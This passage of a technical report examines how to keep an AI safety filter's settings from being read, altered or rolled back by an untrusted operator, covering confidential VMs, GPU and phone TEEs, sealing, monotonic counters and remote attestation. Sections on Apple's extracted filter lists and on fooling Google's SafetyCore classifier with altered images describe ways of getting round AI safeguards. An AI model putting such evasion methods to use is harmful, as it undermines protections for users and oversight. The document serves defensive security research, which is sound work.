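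The findings are least certain for the path that carries the model's weights and the users' data, because it runs through closed-source parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs. Gu and colleagues could see that CUDA fetches encryption keys, but for the rest they had to infer what a secure design would need to do. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

Large models often need several GPUs, but the test machine could attach only one to a confidential virtual machine. The 2025 version of the analysis also cites an NVIDIA presentation for the claim that data travels unencrypted over the links between Hopper GPUs. Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt that data.

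### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the performance overhead on an Intel server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid ran each workload with the protection on and off, using the same hardware, disks and model. Both work at Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but may still have an interest in reporting low overhead.

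| Workload | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard serving software, model with 8 billion parameters | 34–39% less text per second |
| One GPU, modified serving software, model with 72 billion parameters | Median 1.2% less, worst case 6.5% |
| Four GPUs, model with 229 billion parameters | 1.5% less |
| Eight GPUs, same model | 2.8–3.6% less |
| Training on eight GPUs | Each step takes 11–24% longer |

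The high figure in the first row comes mostly from the GPU waiting for data transfers. Without protection, the GPU starts on the next piece of text while the processor is still fetching the previous one. In confidential mode, the standard software leaves the GPU idle until the transfer finishes. The modified software moves the transfer to a separate worker so that the GPU can keep working.

The first two rows are not quite comparable, because the larger model takes longer over each step, so a fixed delay slows it proportionally less. But Asad and Grunseid report that the modification cut the time per token (a word or part of a word) from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the speed without protection. So the improvement seems real, though a hospital that installs standard software would not get it automatically.

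The processor also has to use the encrypted channel each time it gives the GPU a piece of work, which adds about 12 microseconds per instruction. In a test with vLLM, another widely used serving program, each step of text generation needed about 185 such instructions, which added 2.3 milliseconds and reduced the output from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of instructions once and then submitting it as a whole. In a synthetic test that recorded everything, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

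When a model runs on several GPUs, the encrypted links between them also reduce performance, mainly while the model reads the prompt. On eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% when the model wrote 256 tokens and 1.1% when it wrote 2,048. A safety classifier reads a whole message and writes only a few words, so its loss would be at the high end if it ran across several GPUs. An eight-billion-parameter classifier like Llama Guard 3 fits on one GPU, which avoids this loss.

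Other measurements support this. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on the H200, an improved version of the H100, the penalty shrinks as prompts get longer and the GPU handles more of them at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the gap in throughput was fairly stable, but that the larger of two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous users when the protection was on. A hospital that sizes its server for the busiest hour would need to allow for that lower limit.

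Asad and Grunseid found that copying data from the processor to the GPU can be about 15 times slower in confidential mode, which matters when the server loads a model. They did not time the launch of the virtual machine or the checks before it. Confidential mode also disables the GPU's detailed profiling tools, because these could leak protected data, so the hospital's staff have less information for diagnosing slowdowns.

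### Phones and edge devices

Most phones contain Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor between a normal world, where Android and the apps run, and a secure world for a few trusted programs. Secure boot checks the secure world's software. This works better on a phone than on a server because the phone's maker decides what runs in the secure world, and even an owner who takes over Android does not get an administrator account for it.

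TrustZone was designed for small jobs such as checking a fingerprint. A language model needs far more memory, and the hardware can protect only eight regions, each a single unbroken stretch. Llama 3 with eight billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes even when compressed, and current phones have at most 24 gigabytes of memory. Reserving that much permanently would leave too little for everything else. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also tested a simple design, built for comparison, that keeps the model encrypted in flash storage and loads it only when needed. Loading it this way added 11.6 seconds before the first word.

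Their own system fetches and decrypts the later layers while it computes the first ones, which it can do because a model of this kind always uses its layers in the same order. After the answer, it returns memory to the normal world, starting with the last layer and working backwards. It keeps the early layers in place as long as there is room, so the next answer can start sooner.

The system also shares the phone's neural processor, a chip for AI calculations, between the two worlds. Its ordinary driver has about 60,000 lines of code, and an error in any of them could expose the secure world. Wang and colleagues moved only about 1,000 lines into the secure world, enough to start a job and collect the result. The normal world still schedules the jobs, and the small secure driver checks that none have been dropped, repeated or reordered.

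The tests used a development board with 16 gigabytes of memory. Compared with an unprotected model that also loads from flash storage, the protected model took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average to produce the first word, depending on the model and the task, and generated the rest of the text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, it took several times as long to produce the first word with short prompts, but only 13% to 19% longer with prompts of 512 tokens.

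Wang and colleagues designed the system to keep the model secret from the phone's owner. A provider could put a filter and its threshold in the same trusted program, but would need the phone maker's cooperation because outside developers have only limited access to TrustZone. TrustZone also does not encrypt memory, so it protects less well than TDX or SEV-SNP against an owner who opens the device.

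Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) removes some of these limits. It lets a device start confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, whenever enough memory is free. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses CCA for AI agents, systems in which a language model calls other programs to carry out a task. The agent's code, the model and the outside applications may come from companies that do not trust one another, so *AgenTEE* puts them in separate realms. The realms exchange data through shared memory that the phone's operating system cannot read.

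This design covers safety settings more directly than TZ-LLM does. The agent's realm contains the system prompt, with its safety rules and the list of tools the model may use. Its owner sends the prompt only after checking a signed measurement of the realm. The phone's user can still type requests but cannot open the realm and delete a rule.

No commercial device with CCA exists yet, so Abdollahi and colleagues tested a prototype on a small development board. Their design took 4.1% to 5.1% longer to produce a complete answer than ordinary programs on the same board. With a one-billion-parameter model, a chatbot's answer took 290 seconds with the protection and 278 without it. The board ran the model without a GPU or neural processor. On faster hardware, the fixed time the protection adds could make up a larger share of the total, so these percentages are a poor guide to future phones.

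### What the host still controls

All these designs let the host manage the machine, partly to keep the trusted software small. In CCA, for example, the hypervisor, which is excluded from the trusted software, has about 300,000 lines of code, while the trusted program that supervises it has about 27,000. As a result, the operator keeps several powers that encryption cannot remove.

The host controls when the virtual machine gets processor time and how much memory it has. The hospital's administrator can pause the machine in the middle of a request and resume it an hour later. A filter that checked its expiry date just before the pause may then act on an hour-old result, though the pause does not change the threshold.

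All network traffic also passes through the host. Encryption keeps the administrator from reading or altering messages between the virtual machine and the provider, but the administrator can still delay or drop them, so a freeze attack remains possible. The administrator can also refuse to start the virtual machine, since neither the processor's protection nor the GPU's covers availability.

The host also manages the disk. A confidential virtual machine loses the contents of its memory when it stops, so it must save to disk any data it will need after a restart. It can encrypt the disk and detect altered data, but this does not prevent rollback, because an old copy of the whole disk still decrypts correctly.

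## Storing settings against reading, alteration and rollback

Encrypting the settings on the disk does not by itself keep the hospital's administrator from reading them. The filter must open the file without anyone typing in a password, so the key, or some means of getting it, has to be on the same machine. If ordinary software fetches and uses the key, the administrator can watch that software as it runs.

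### Apple's safety files

In July 2025 a programmer using the name BlueFalconHD published a GitHub repository of decrypted safety files from Apple Intelligence, the AI features of Apple's phones and computers. The files limit what models on the device may take in or produce. Apple ships them encrypted, but BlueFalconHD had recovered the key. Hacker News Highlights' *Extracted Apple Intelligence safety filters, Loss of individuality in society, Bitchat* (2025) lists the announcement among the top ten posts of 7 July on Hacker News, a forum for programmers.

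The files list words and search patterns by the feature they apply to. On the forum, trebligdivad pointed out one file that combines phrases about death with the correct capitalisation of Apple's product names. Another lists politicians, including Boris Johnson and Cyril Ramaphosa. A reader called comex found that the file for user-requested summaries rejects only two expressions: "golliwogg", an old racial caricature, and "granular mango serpent", probably a test phrase. When comex tried the feature, summaries containing "death" appeared as usual, but text that should have produced either expression led to an error message. comex's unverified report suggests that the published file matches the one in use.

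BlueFalconHD showed that a device's owner can read these files, but not that an Apple device would accept an edited version. If the encryption is symmetric, whoever recovers the key can also encrypt an edited list, but a device that also checks a signature would reject it. Being able to read a word list still helps someone get around it, because they can see what it misses. One forum reader noticed that the phrases about death did not seem to include "unalive", a common online euphemism.

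### Models stored on phones

An operator may also want to read the classifier that produces the scores. Google's SafetyCore service, introduced on Android phones in November 2024, contains an image classifier, and Google Messages blurs a picture if the classifier detects nudity. The pictures never leave the phone, which protects the user's privacy but also means that the user has a copy of the classifier. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) examined the service on a Pixel 6, found the classifier unencrypted among its files, and copied it.

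With their copy of the classifier, they could work out how each pixel affects the scores and find changes that people would hardly notice but that reverse the decision. They altered three harmless pictures this way, and Google Messages blurred all of them. They write that the same method lets an explicit picture through unblurred, but for ethical reasons they show no example. They did not have to change anything on the phone. Since all Android phones share the classifier, a picture prepared with one copy should also work on other people's phones.

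Encrypting the file would have made it harder to copy, but not impossible. Guyomard and colleagues note that a user with administrator access can capture a model while an app loads it into memory. They add that fooling a model by altering its input is harder with text than with images, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but not a word. Even so, a hospital employee with a copy of the classifier could test thousands of rewordings without the provider noticing.

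Apple's encryption for models inside iPhone apps held up better in one test. Apple keeps the key on its own server, and the phone downloads it when the app first starts, using FairPlay, a copy-protection system whose code is heavily disguised. Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, reports that he could not extract the key, but could attach a debugging tool to the running app, call the model with his own inputs and modify its predictions. If a safety filter relied on such a model, an attacker could change the filter's decisions without decrypting the model.

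### Hiding the key in the program

Obfuscation disguises a program so that people cannot understand its code. It slows attackers down, as Pastuszak found, but a provider would like a guarantee that an attack would take prohibitively long. Cryptographers have studied whether any general method can provide that guarantee.

An ideal obfuscator O would turn any program P into a program O(P) that behaves identically but reveals nothing more than P's answers do. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues defined this precisely in 2001, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, and called it a "virtual black box". For every efficient attacker A, who studies the code, there must be an efficient simulator S, which can only run P on inputs of its choice, such that for every program P

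|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(|P|) = 1]| ≤ α(|P|)

Here |P| is the program's size, S^P means that S can query P, and α is a function that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. In other words, if the attacker can answer a yes-or-no question by studying the code, the simulator can answer it almost as well without seeing the code.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most of cryptography also assumes. Under that assumption there is a family of functions F, and a yes-or-no property π of those functions, with two features:

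- Given any program that computes a function f in F, one can efficiently compute π(f).
- Given only the ability to query a randomly chosen f, no efficient algorithm can find π(f) much better than by guessing.

Two programs illustrate the idea behind the proof. Program C returns a secret number when given a certain long password, and zero otherwise. Program D takes another program and returns yes if that program returns the secret number for the password. Someone who has the code of both can run D on C and get a yes, no matter how well the two are obfuscated. Someone who can only query them will almost never guess the password, so C looks like a program that always returns zero. The full proof combines the two into one program.

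In the full version, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) strengthen the result by showing that, for some families of programs, anyone who has an efficient program with the same behaviour can reconstruct the original source code. They also construct encryption schemes that meet the standard definitions of security, but whose key anyone can compute from any program that encrypts with it. They admit that their examples are somewhat contrived, and the theorem does not show that secrets can be extracted from every program. A provider might still be able to hide a key in a particular program, but it would need a separate argument that the key is safe there.

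Barak and colleagues also suggested weaker goals, including indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. Attackers broke building blocks of several early constructions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) then gave a construction based on better-established assumptions. So a general obfuscator of this weaker type probably exists, though known constructions are far too slow for a program like a safety classifier.

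The weaker type also does not guarantee that a particular key stays hidden. It hides whatever some other program of the same size and behaviour could hide, but it does not hide the key if every such program reveals it. No form of obfuscation can hide what the operator can learn from the program's answers, including roughly where the threshold lies.

Obfuscation doesn't prevent copying or rollback either. An obfuscated program is still a file, and it must behave like the original program. If the provider obfuscates a filter with version 6 built in, the administrator can keep a copy and run it after version 7 arrives, and that copy will still block only at 0.60 and above.

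### Sealing the settings to a chip

Sealing means encrypting data so that only a given chip, running given software, can decrypt them. With a TPM, the security chip that holds the boot measurements, it works as follows:

1. The installation program creates a random key and encrypts the settings file with it. A TPM can seal only a small item, so it will protect the key instead of the whole file.
2. The program gives the TPM this key and the register values that must be present when any software asks for it back.
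3. The TPM encrypts the key with another key that never leaves the chip, and ties the result to the required register values. The program saves this sealed key on the ordinary disk.
4. At the next start, measured boot fills the registers again, and the filter sends the sealed key to the TPM.
5. If the registers hold the required values, the TPM returns the key and the filter decrypts its settings. If not, the TPM refuses.

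In the earlier toy example, the register held 43 after the firmware and the operating system had loaded. The provider would seal the key to 43, because the filter needs the key before it can load the settings. If the administrator starts a modified operating system whose hash is 18 instead of 17, the register holds 44 and the TPM does not release the key.

On an ordinary server, an administrator of the approved operating system can still read the key from the filter's memory. The administrator can also seal a file with a threshold of 0.60 to the same register value, because a TPM will normally seal data for anyone who can use it. The filter therefore still has to check the provider's signature after it decrypts the file.

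A trusted execution environment fixes the first weakness, because the administrator cannot read its memory. On AMD's SEV-SNP, a confidential virtual machine can ask the security processor for a sealing key, which the processor computes as

K = KDF(chip secret, launch measurement)

where KDF is a key derivation function, a method of turning a secret and other data into a key. The host cannot ask for the key on the virtual machine's behalf. If the administrator edits the filter, the measurement changes and the processor computes a different key. The same happens if the administrator moves the disk to another server, because every chip has its own secret.

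This strictness complicates legitimate updates. When the provider corrects an error in the filter, the new program has a new measurement and cannot open what the old one sealed. The provider can send the settings again, or the old program can check the new one and then pass it the settings. Some TEEs can instead seal data to the company that signed a program, so that any program the provider has signed can open it. But that includes old versions with known flaws, unless the key also depends on a minimum security version. If the processor fails, nobody can recover the sealed copy, so the provider needs its own copy of anything it cannot recreate.

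### A sealed copy of version 6

Suppose the filter seals version 6 in May and version 7 on 1 June, and the filter program does not change. The chip secret and the measurement are the same both times, so the sealing key is too. The administrator copies the disk on 31 May and restores that copy on 2 June. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes the same key, the filter decrypts version 6, and the provider's signature on it is valid. The filter then uses a threshold of 0.60.

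An administrator who restores an old copy of the disk also restores its record of the newest version, so checking the version number in the signed manifest does not detect the rollback. Including the settings in the virtual machine's measurement does not prevent the rollback either, because the administrator can start the old virtual machine with its old disk, and the old measurement produces the key that unlocks that disk.

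### Adding a monotonic counter

The filter can store the newest version number in a monotonic counter, which restoring a backup cannot lower, and accept a settings file only if its version number is at least the counter's value. After the update to version 7, the counter holds 7, so the filter rejects version 6 from any backup.

The filter cannot write the file and raise the counter at the same moment, so the operator, who controls the power, can cut it between the two steps. The result depends on which step came first. The table applies to a filter that keeps the old file until it has written the new one completely.

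| Order and moment of the power cut | File on disk | Counter | What happens at restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either step | 6 | 6 | The filter accepts version 6 and can fetch version 7 again |
| File first, cut before raising the counter | 7 | 6 | The filter accepts version 7, but would also accept a restored version 6 |
| Counter first, cut before writing the file | 6 | 7 | The filter rejects version 6 and has no valid settings |
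| After both steps | 7 | 7 | The filter accepts version 7 and rejects version 6 |

Writing the file before raising the counter is usually better for settings. If an accidental power cut comes between the two steps, the filter finds version 7 when it restarts, raises the counter to 7 and only then starts to handle requests. The file's version number has to be "at least" the counter's value, because requiring equal numbers would mean rejecting version 7 here and causing a needless outage.

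An administrator who deliberately cuts the power can restore version 6 before the restart, and the filter will accept it because the counter still holds 6. The administrator gains no more from this than from blocking version 7 on the network, and the expiry date limits both attacks. But the provider should not treat the update as complete until it has proof that the counter holds 7.

Raising the counter first prevents the filter from going back to version 6, but a power cut before version 7 is saved stops the service until the provider sends it again. The hospital could probably tolerate that for settings. For data that exist only on its own server, such as a record of requests already used under a licence, a power cut at that point could leave the hospital with no valid copy.

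The filter must also check that the value it reads comes from the right counter. Messages between a confidential virtual machine and a TPM pass through the host, so the administrator could intercept the filter's request and return "6". To prevent this, the filter sends a nonce, and the TPM signs the nonce and the counter's value with a key that the provider recorded at enrolment. The administrator may be able to delete the counter and create a new one, but in the current TPM standard a new counter starts above the highest value that any earlier counter on the chip has reached. Replacing the counter therefore makes the filter reject its settings but does not restore version 6.

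### Keeping one history

Settings are easier to protect than data the virtual machine produces itself, because the provider signs only one set of settings for each version number. Suppose a licence allows 10,000 requests a day and the virtual machine saves a running total. If it sends out an answer before it has safely recorded the request, the administrator can cut the power and restore the previous total, and the request is not counted. The machine should therefore save the new total and raise the counter before it releases the answer.

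Researchers call the general goal state continuity: after any interruption, a program must continue from its latest state, and it must not develop two different histories from the same point. Memoir, a system that researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University published in 2011, achieves this with a hash chain. Before the program carries out a request, Memoir computes

new = H(old || request)

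and stores the result in the TPM's permanent memory. The program's saved state includes the value that was current when it was saved. If that matches the TPM's value at restart, the state is the latest. If it is one step behind because of a power cut, the program must carry out the interrupted request again, and no other request will produce the value in the TPM. An administrator who dislikes an outcome therefore cannot cut the power and try a different request from the same starting point.

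Cloning can leave two versions of the settings in use at once, without a power cut. The administrator can start the same virtual machine twice on one server, and both copies get the same sealing key. If the first copy checks the counter only when it starts, it can keep using version 6 after the second has installed version 7. The administrator could then show the provider the second copy while the hospital's staff use the first.

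To detect a second copy, each copy can raise a separate, shared counter when it starts and remember the result. If the first copy gets 12 and the second gets 13, the first will find 13 at its next check and can stop. It has to check regularly, and a copy that the host has paused cannot check until it runs again. Checking before every request gives the best protection, but a slow counter would then delay every request.

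### Where to keep the counter

The TPM is the cheapest option on most servers because it is already installed. It has a few kilobytes of permanent memory, which manufacturers commonly rate for about 100,000 writes. At twelve new versions a year, reaching that limit would take more than 8,000 years. But if the hospital's server handled one request per second and wrote to the TPM each time, it would reach the limit in about 28 hours. Memoir has a faster variant that keeps the hash chain in a register, which does not wear out, and writes to permanent memory only at shutdown. This variant needs a backup power supply that lasts long enough for the final write and that the operator cannot disconnect.

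Many phones have replay-protected flash, a small area of the storage chip usually called RPMB. The manufacturer writes a secret key to the chip once, and the processor's secure world holds the same key. Each write must carry a check value computed from the key and the chip's current write count, so the chip rejects a write recorded earlier. The processor sends a nonce with each read to detect replayed responses. The area is large enough for whole settings files, not only a version number. An owner could replace the storage chip with a blank one and start again from zero, so the secure world must refuse to pair with a second chip.

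A hardware security module is a separate card or box that stores keys and can run a few approved operations inside a protected case. It is faster than a TPM and far more expensive. Most modules can copy their contents to a second module so that a failure does not destroy the keys. Whoever controls backups may also be able to clone the counter or restore an old value, so the provider has to hold the backup credentials even if the module is in the hospital.

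A group of servers can also store the counter for one another. ROTE, which a team led from ETH Zurich published in 2017, does this with Intel's SGX, a TEE for single programs. The researchers found that each increase of the counters Intel then offered for SGX took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and that their memory wore out after about a million writes. ROTE instead keeps the counters in the protected memory of several machines, and an update takes one or two milliseconds on a local network.

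The group must work even if f machines are compromised and u machines are unreachable, which requires

n = f + 2u + 1

machines. Each update must reach f + u + 1 of them, and a server that restarts must hear from the same number. With f = 1 and u = 1, the group has four machines and each operation needs three. Any two sets of three out of four have at least two machines in common. At most one of those is compromised, so the restarting server always hears from at least one honest machine that knows the latest value.

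The approaches differ roughly as follows, though individual products vary:

| Storage | Capacity | Write limit | Time per update | Resistance to cloning and rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | A few kilobytes | Often about 100,000 writes | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Good if the filter checks that it is talking to the enrolled chip |
| Replay-protected flash | Up to several megabytes | About 4 billion by its write count, though the flash may wear out sooner | Milliseconds | Good if the processor refuses to pair with a new storage chip |
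| Hardware security module | Megabytes or more | Rarely matters | Milliseconds | Depends on who controls the backups |
| Replicated counter (ROTE) | Memory of the other servers | None, because it uses ordinary memory | 1–2 milliseconds on a local network | Fails if the operator can reset every machine |

ROTE assumes that an attacker cannot reset every machine in the group, but the hospital's administrator can switch off the whole server room. The provider would therefore have to count all the hospital's machines as compromised. If the hospital contributes two, then f = 2, and tolerating one unreachable machine requires a group of five. The other three would have to be outside the hospital, and because each operation needs four machines, the filter could not restart safely without a network connection.

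## Proving remotely which settings are in force

A confidential virtual machine protects whichever threshold it loaded, whether 0.30 or 0.60, and the provider cannot directly see which one the hospital is using. Remote attestation gives the provider a hardware-signed statement of which software and settings the machine loaded.

### Who does what

The IETF's *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) gives a common vocabulary for such systems. In an example similar to the hospital's, a manufacturer wants to keep a machine-learning model secret, possibly from its own customers, so it checks each device before releasing the model or its key.

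| Role | Task | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its hardware, software and settings | The confidential virtual machine and the processor that measures it |
| Endorser | Confirms that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware | Intel |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that a correct system should have | The provider for its image and settings, Intel for the TDX module |
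| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those values and issues a result | A service that the provider runs |
| Relying party | Decides what to do on the basis of the result | The provider's licensing department |

One organisation can hold several roles, as the provider does here. If a health regulator also wants proof, the hospital can give it in two ways. In the background-check model, the hospital's machine sends its evidence to the regulator, which forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the machine gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. The regulator then needs only the verifier's public key and does not have to understand Intel's formats. But the signed result can go out of date. A result issued in May for version 6 still has a valid signature in June, so it needs a short expiry.

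### One exchange from start to finish

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes a security company's test of attestation on Google's cloud, using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. With the hospital's server in place of Google's, the processor's part of the exchange would go like this:

1. The provider's verifier sends a fresh nonce.
2. Software in the virtual machine creates a key pair for an encrypted connection, and a certificate containing the public key. It then asks the processor for a report. The report has a data field of 64 bytes that the software can fill, and it puts in the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
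3. The processor adds the measurement of the TDX module, the launch measurement of the virtual machine and the four runtime registers. It also adds a check value, which only software on the same machine can verify.
4. The host passes the report to the quoting enclave, an Intel program that runs in its own TEE. This program verifies the check value and signs the report. Intel calls the signed version a quote.
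5. The virtual machine sends the verifier the quote, the connection certificate and the Intel certificates needed to check the signature.
6. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce, the certificate's hash and the measurements, and issues a result.
7. The provider opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the other end uses the certificate from step 2.

The host carries the report in step 4 but cannot change it unnoticed, because the check value would no longer match.

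To check the signature, the verifier follows a certificate chain. The quoting enclave signs the quote with an attestation key. A key specific to that processor certifies the attestation key, an Intel certificate covers the processor's key, and Intel's root certificate covers that Intel certificate. The verifier needs only the root certificate beforehand, though it should also fetch Intel's list of revoked certificates. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the quote also contains the security version of Intel's trusted components. The provider can therefore refuse a server whose administrator has not installed the latest fixes.

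A valid chain shows that the chip is genuine, but not that it belongs to the hospital. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to a company network that should admit the company's own laptops, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. So the provider also checks the chip's identity against the one it recorded at enrolment.

The comparison with reference values is reliable only if those values are correct. CENSUS built a Linux image, calculated what the registers should contain and matched one of them exactly. It also rebuilt the quoting enclave from Intel's published code and got the expected hash. It could not rebuild the TDX module, because Intel offered no way to do so, or the virtual machine's firmware, because Google had not published the source code. The hospital's provider can supply its own firmware, but it has to trust Intel about the module. It also has to trust Intel not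 to misuse its signing keys because, as CENSUS points out, Intel could sign a false quote that passes every check.

Intel also runs a verification service that accepts a quote and returns a signed verdict. CENSUS found a bug in it during the test and advises customers to compare the verdict with the original quote. A provider that checks quotes itself doesn't need to trust this service.

Step 7 is necessary because the first six steps only show that an approved virtual machine exists somewhere. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that the evidence must also be tied to the endpoint that receives the data. Otherwise the administrator could forward the nonce to an approved machine and answer the provider from another. The private key for the connection never leaves the virtual machine, so no other machine can complete step 7.

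### How the settings enter the evidence

The simplest way to attest the settings is to build them into the virtual machine's image. The launch measurement then covers them, and the provider does not have to rely on a separate program to load them correctly. The toy hash function from the section on measured boot keeps the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the image is the number 17, which stands for all the software, followed by the threshold. The image with version 6 is then 1760 and has a measurement of 14, while the image with version 7 is 1730 and has a measurement of 81.

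On 1 June the provider adds 81 to its list of accepted values. If it gives the hospital a week to install the new image, it removes 14, the value for version 6, on 8 June. Until then both versions pass. If the provider forgets to remove 14, version 6 will pass indefinitely.

Changing the settings also requires a new image and a restart, and data sealed to the old measurement can't be decrypted under the new one. A provider with 40 customers, each with its own settings, would have to build 480 images a year to update every customer's settings monthly. Building settings into the image therefore suits rules that rarely change.

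The alternative is to leave the settings out of the image and load them after launch. The image contains the filter program and the provider's public key. When the program starts, it checks the signature, machine identifier and expiry date on version 7 of the settings file, and compares the version number with the monotonic counter. It then hashes the file into a runtime register before accepting any requests. The launch measurement shows that the program performs these checks, and the register shows which file it loaded.

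Suppose the provider reserves one of Intel's four runtime registers for settings. The register starts at zero and follows the same formula as in measured boot:

| Settings loaded since launch | Launch measurement | Settings register |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 17 | 0030 gives 30 |
| Version 6 | 17 | 0060 gives 60 |
| Version 6, then version 7 | 17 | 6030 gives 16 |
| Version 7, then version 6 | 17 | 3060 gives 53 |

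The launch measurement stays the same, so the provider can change the settings without a new image or a restart. But the register reflects every file loaded since launch. A machine that started with version 7 and one that switched to it later have different register values, although both now use 0.30. The verifier therefore also needs the log of loaded files.

AMD's processors have no such registers, so there the program has to put the hash of the settings into the report's data field. Two 256-bit hashes already fill 64 bytes. To include the nonce, the connection certificate and the settings, the program can hash them together:

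data = H(nonce || H(certificate) || H(settings))

The verifier knows all three and can repeat the calculation. Unlike the register, the data field keeps no history, because the program refills it for each report. As with measured boot, neither method detects a later change to the threshold in memory.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the same idea to a funding agency. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot write to please the model. The hardware signs a record containing the model's output and the hashes of the application, the model and the scoring rules. An auditor can then confirm that the agency used the declared rules.

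A hash does not hide a short setting. If a file contains only a threshold from 0 to 1 with two decimal places, anyone who sees the file's hash can hash all 101 possible values and find the match. If the setting is secret and outsiders will see the evidence, the provider should add a long random value to the file before hashing it.

### Changes after the report

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. An attestation system can only limit how old the evidence may be, using signed timestamps, nonces, or epoch identifiers, which are values that a central service sends to all participants at intervals. Timestamps work badly in the hospital because many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to use the administrator's. A nonce requires no clock on the hospital's server, but it only proves that the signature is recent.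 The program may have hashed the settings weeks earlier, when it started.

If the filter hashes the settings file at launch but reads the threshold from disk for each request, the hospital's administrator can swap the file after launch, and the provider's daily check will still show version 7. To prevent this, the filter has to copy the file into protected memory, hash that copy and use only that copy afterwards.

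Hashing a small settings file takes almost no time. Training data can be too large for protected memory, so the system in *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) hashes each record when the program reads it from disk. Analysing a collection of books this way took 577 minutes, compared with 332 minutes without hashing. When the whole collection fitted into protected memory, hashing it once took three seconds.

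The administrator can also stop the virtual machine at 9:05 and start an old one with version 6. The old machine lacks the key for the provider's connection, so if a connection were open, it would break and the provider would notice. Otherwise, the hospital could use version 6 for almost a day. More frequent checks shorten that period. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network in which each machine proves its state about every 72 minutes.

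An attested program that checks the monotonic counter will not go back to version 6 between the provider's checks, but the administrator may still run a second virtual machine beside it. To keep that machine from being useful, the provider has to withhold the model's key from any machine without a valid report.

### Combining the processor's and the GPU's reports

The processor's quote does not cover the GPU, which signs its own report. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's GPU derives its signing key from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware, so changing the firmware changes the key. The verifier checks the certificates and the signature, then compares each measurement in the report with a list of allowed values.

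Two valid reports do not show that the two chips are working together. The administrator could combine the virtual machine's quote with a report from a genuine GPU in another server, and connect the virtual machine to a device that imitates a GPU. If the classifier ran on that device, the device could return a score of 0.1 for every message, and the filter would block nothing even though the threshold was still 0.30.

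One way to bind the reports is to nest them. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware*, the virtual machine collects the GPU's report first and embeds it in the data field of its own quote, presumably as a hash because the field is small. The processor's signature then covers the GPU's report, so the administrator cannot substitute another one later. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential virtual machines, also combines the evidence from both chips and has a central service check it.

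But nesting shows only that the virtual machine received this report, not where it sends its data. The encrypted channel between the chips provides the second link. Chantasantitam and colleagues explain that the key exchange at launch ties all later traffic to the GPU that produced the report. The driver in the virtual machine carries out this exchange, and a malicious driver could interfere with it. CENSUS warns that the GPU's report does not cover the driver, so the virtual machine's own measurements have to cover it.

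In April 2025, Intel's service for checking the processor and GPU together did not work on Google's cloud, so CENSUS linked the two checks by hand. Its client first verified the processor's quote, then connected to the software that the quote covered, and that software checked the GPU. The client could rely on the GPU check because it had already verified the software that performed it.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

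Jin and colleagues carried out the most direct test of attestation for a safety filter. They consider a developer who offers an AI agent to the public and claims that a filter checks its answers. Users cannot see whether the filter runs. The developer controls the system, as the hospital controls its server, and the users are in the provider's position.

Jin and colleagues put the filter into a wrapper program whose code is public. The wrapper runs in an AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's TEE for its rented servers, and the enclave measures it at launch. The developer then loads the agent, which can stay secret, and all messages to and from the agent pass through the wrapper. For each answer, the enclave signs a statement containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the answer. The user compares the measurement with that of the public code and recalculates the hash.

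They built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and reply to people on messaging services, and used GPT-5.1 as its model. They tried one filter that used Llama Guard 3 to detect unsafe content and another that used Loki, a fact-checking tool that searches the web for evidence. Besides the ten trials with altered filter code, they changed a random byte of the signed statement 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times. The user's check detected every change.

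| Task | Inside the enclave | Without the enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Agent's answer, chat messages | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Agent's answer, factual questions | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Signing a statement took another 98 milliseconds on average, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The percentages are rough because times inside the enclave varied by more than the average difference in every row. Still, a delay this short would hardly bother someone chatting with an agent.

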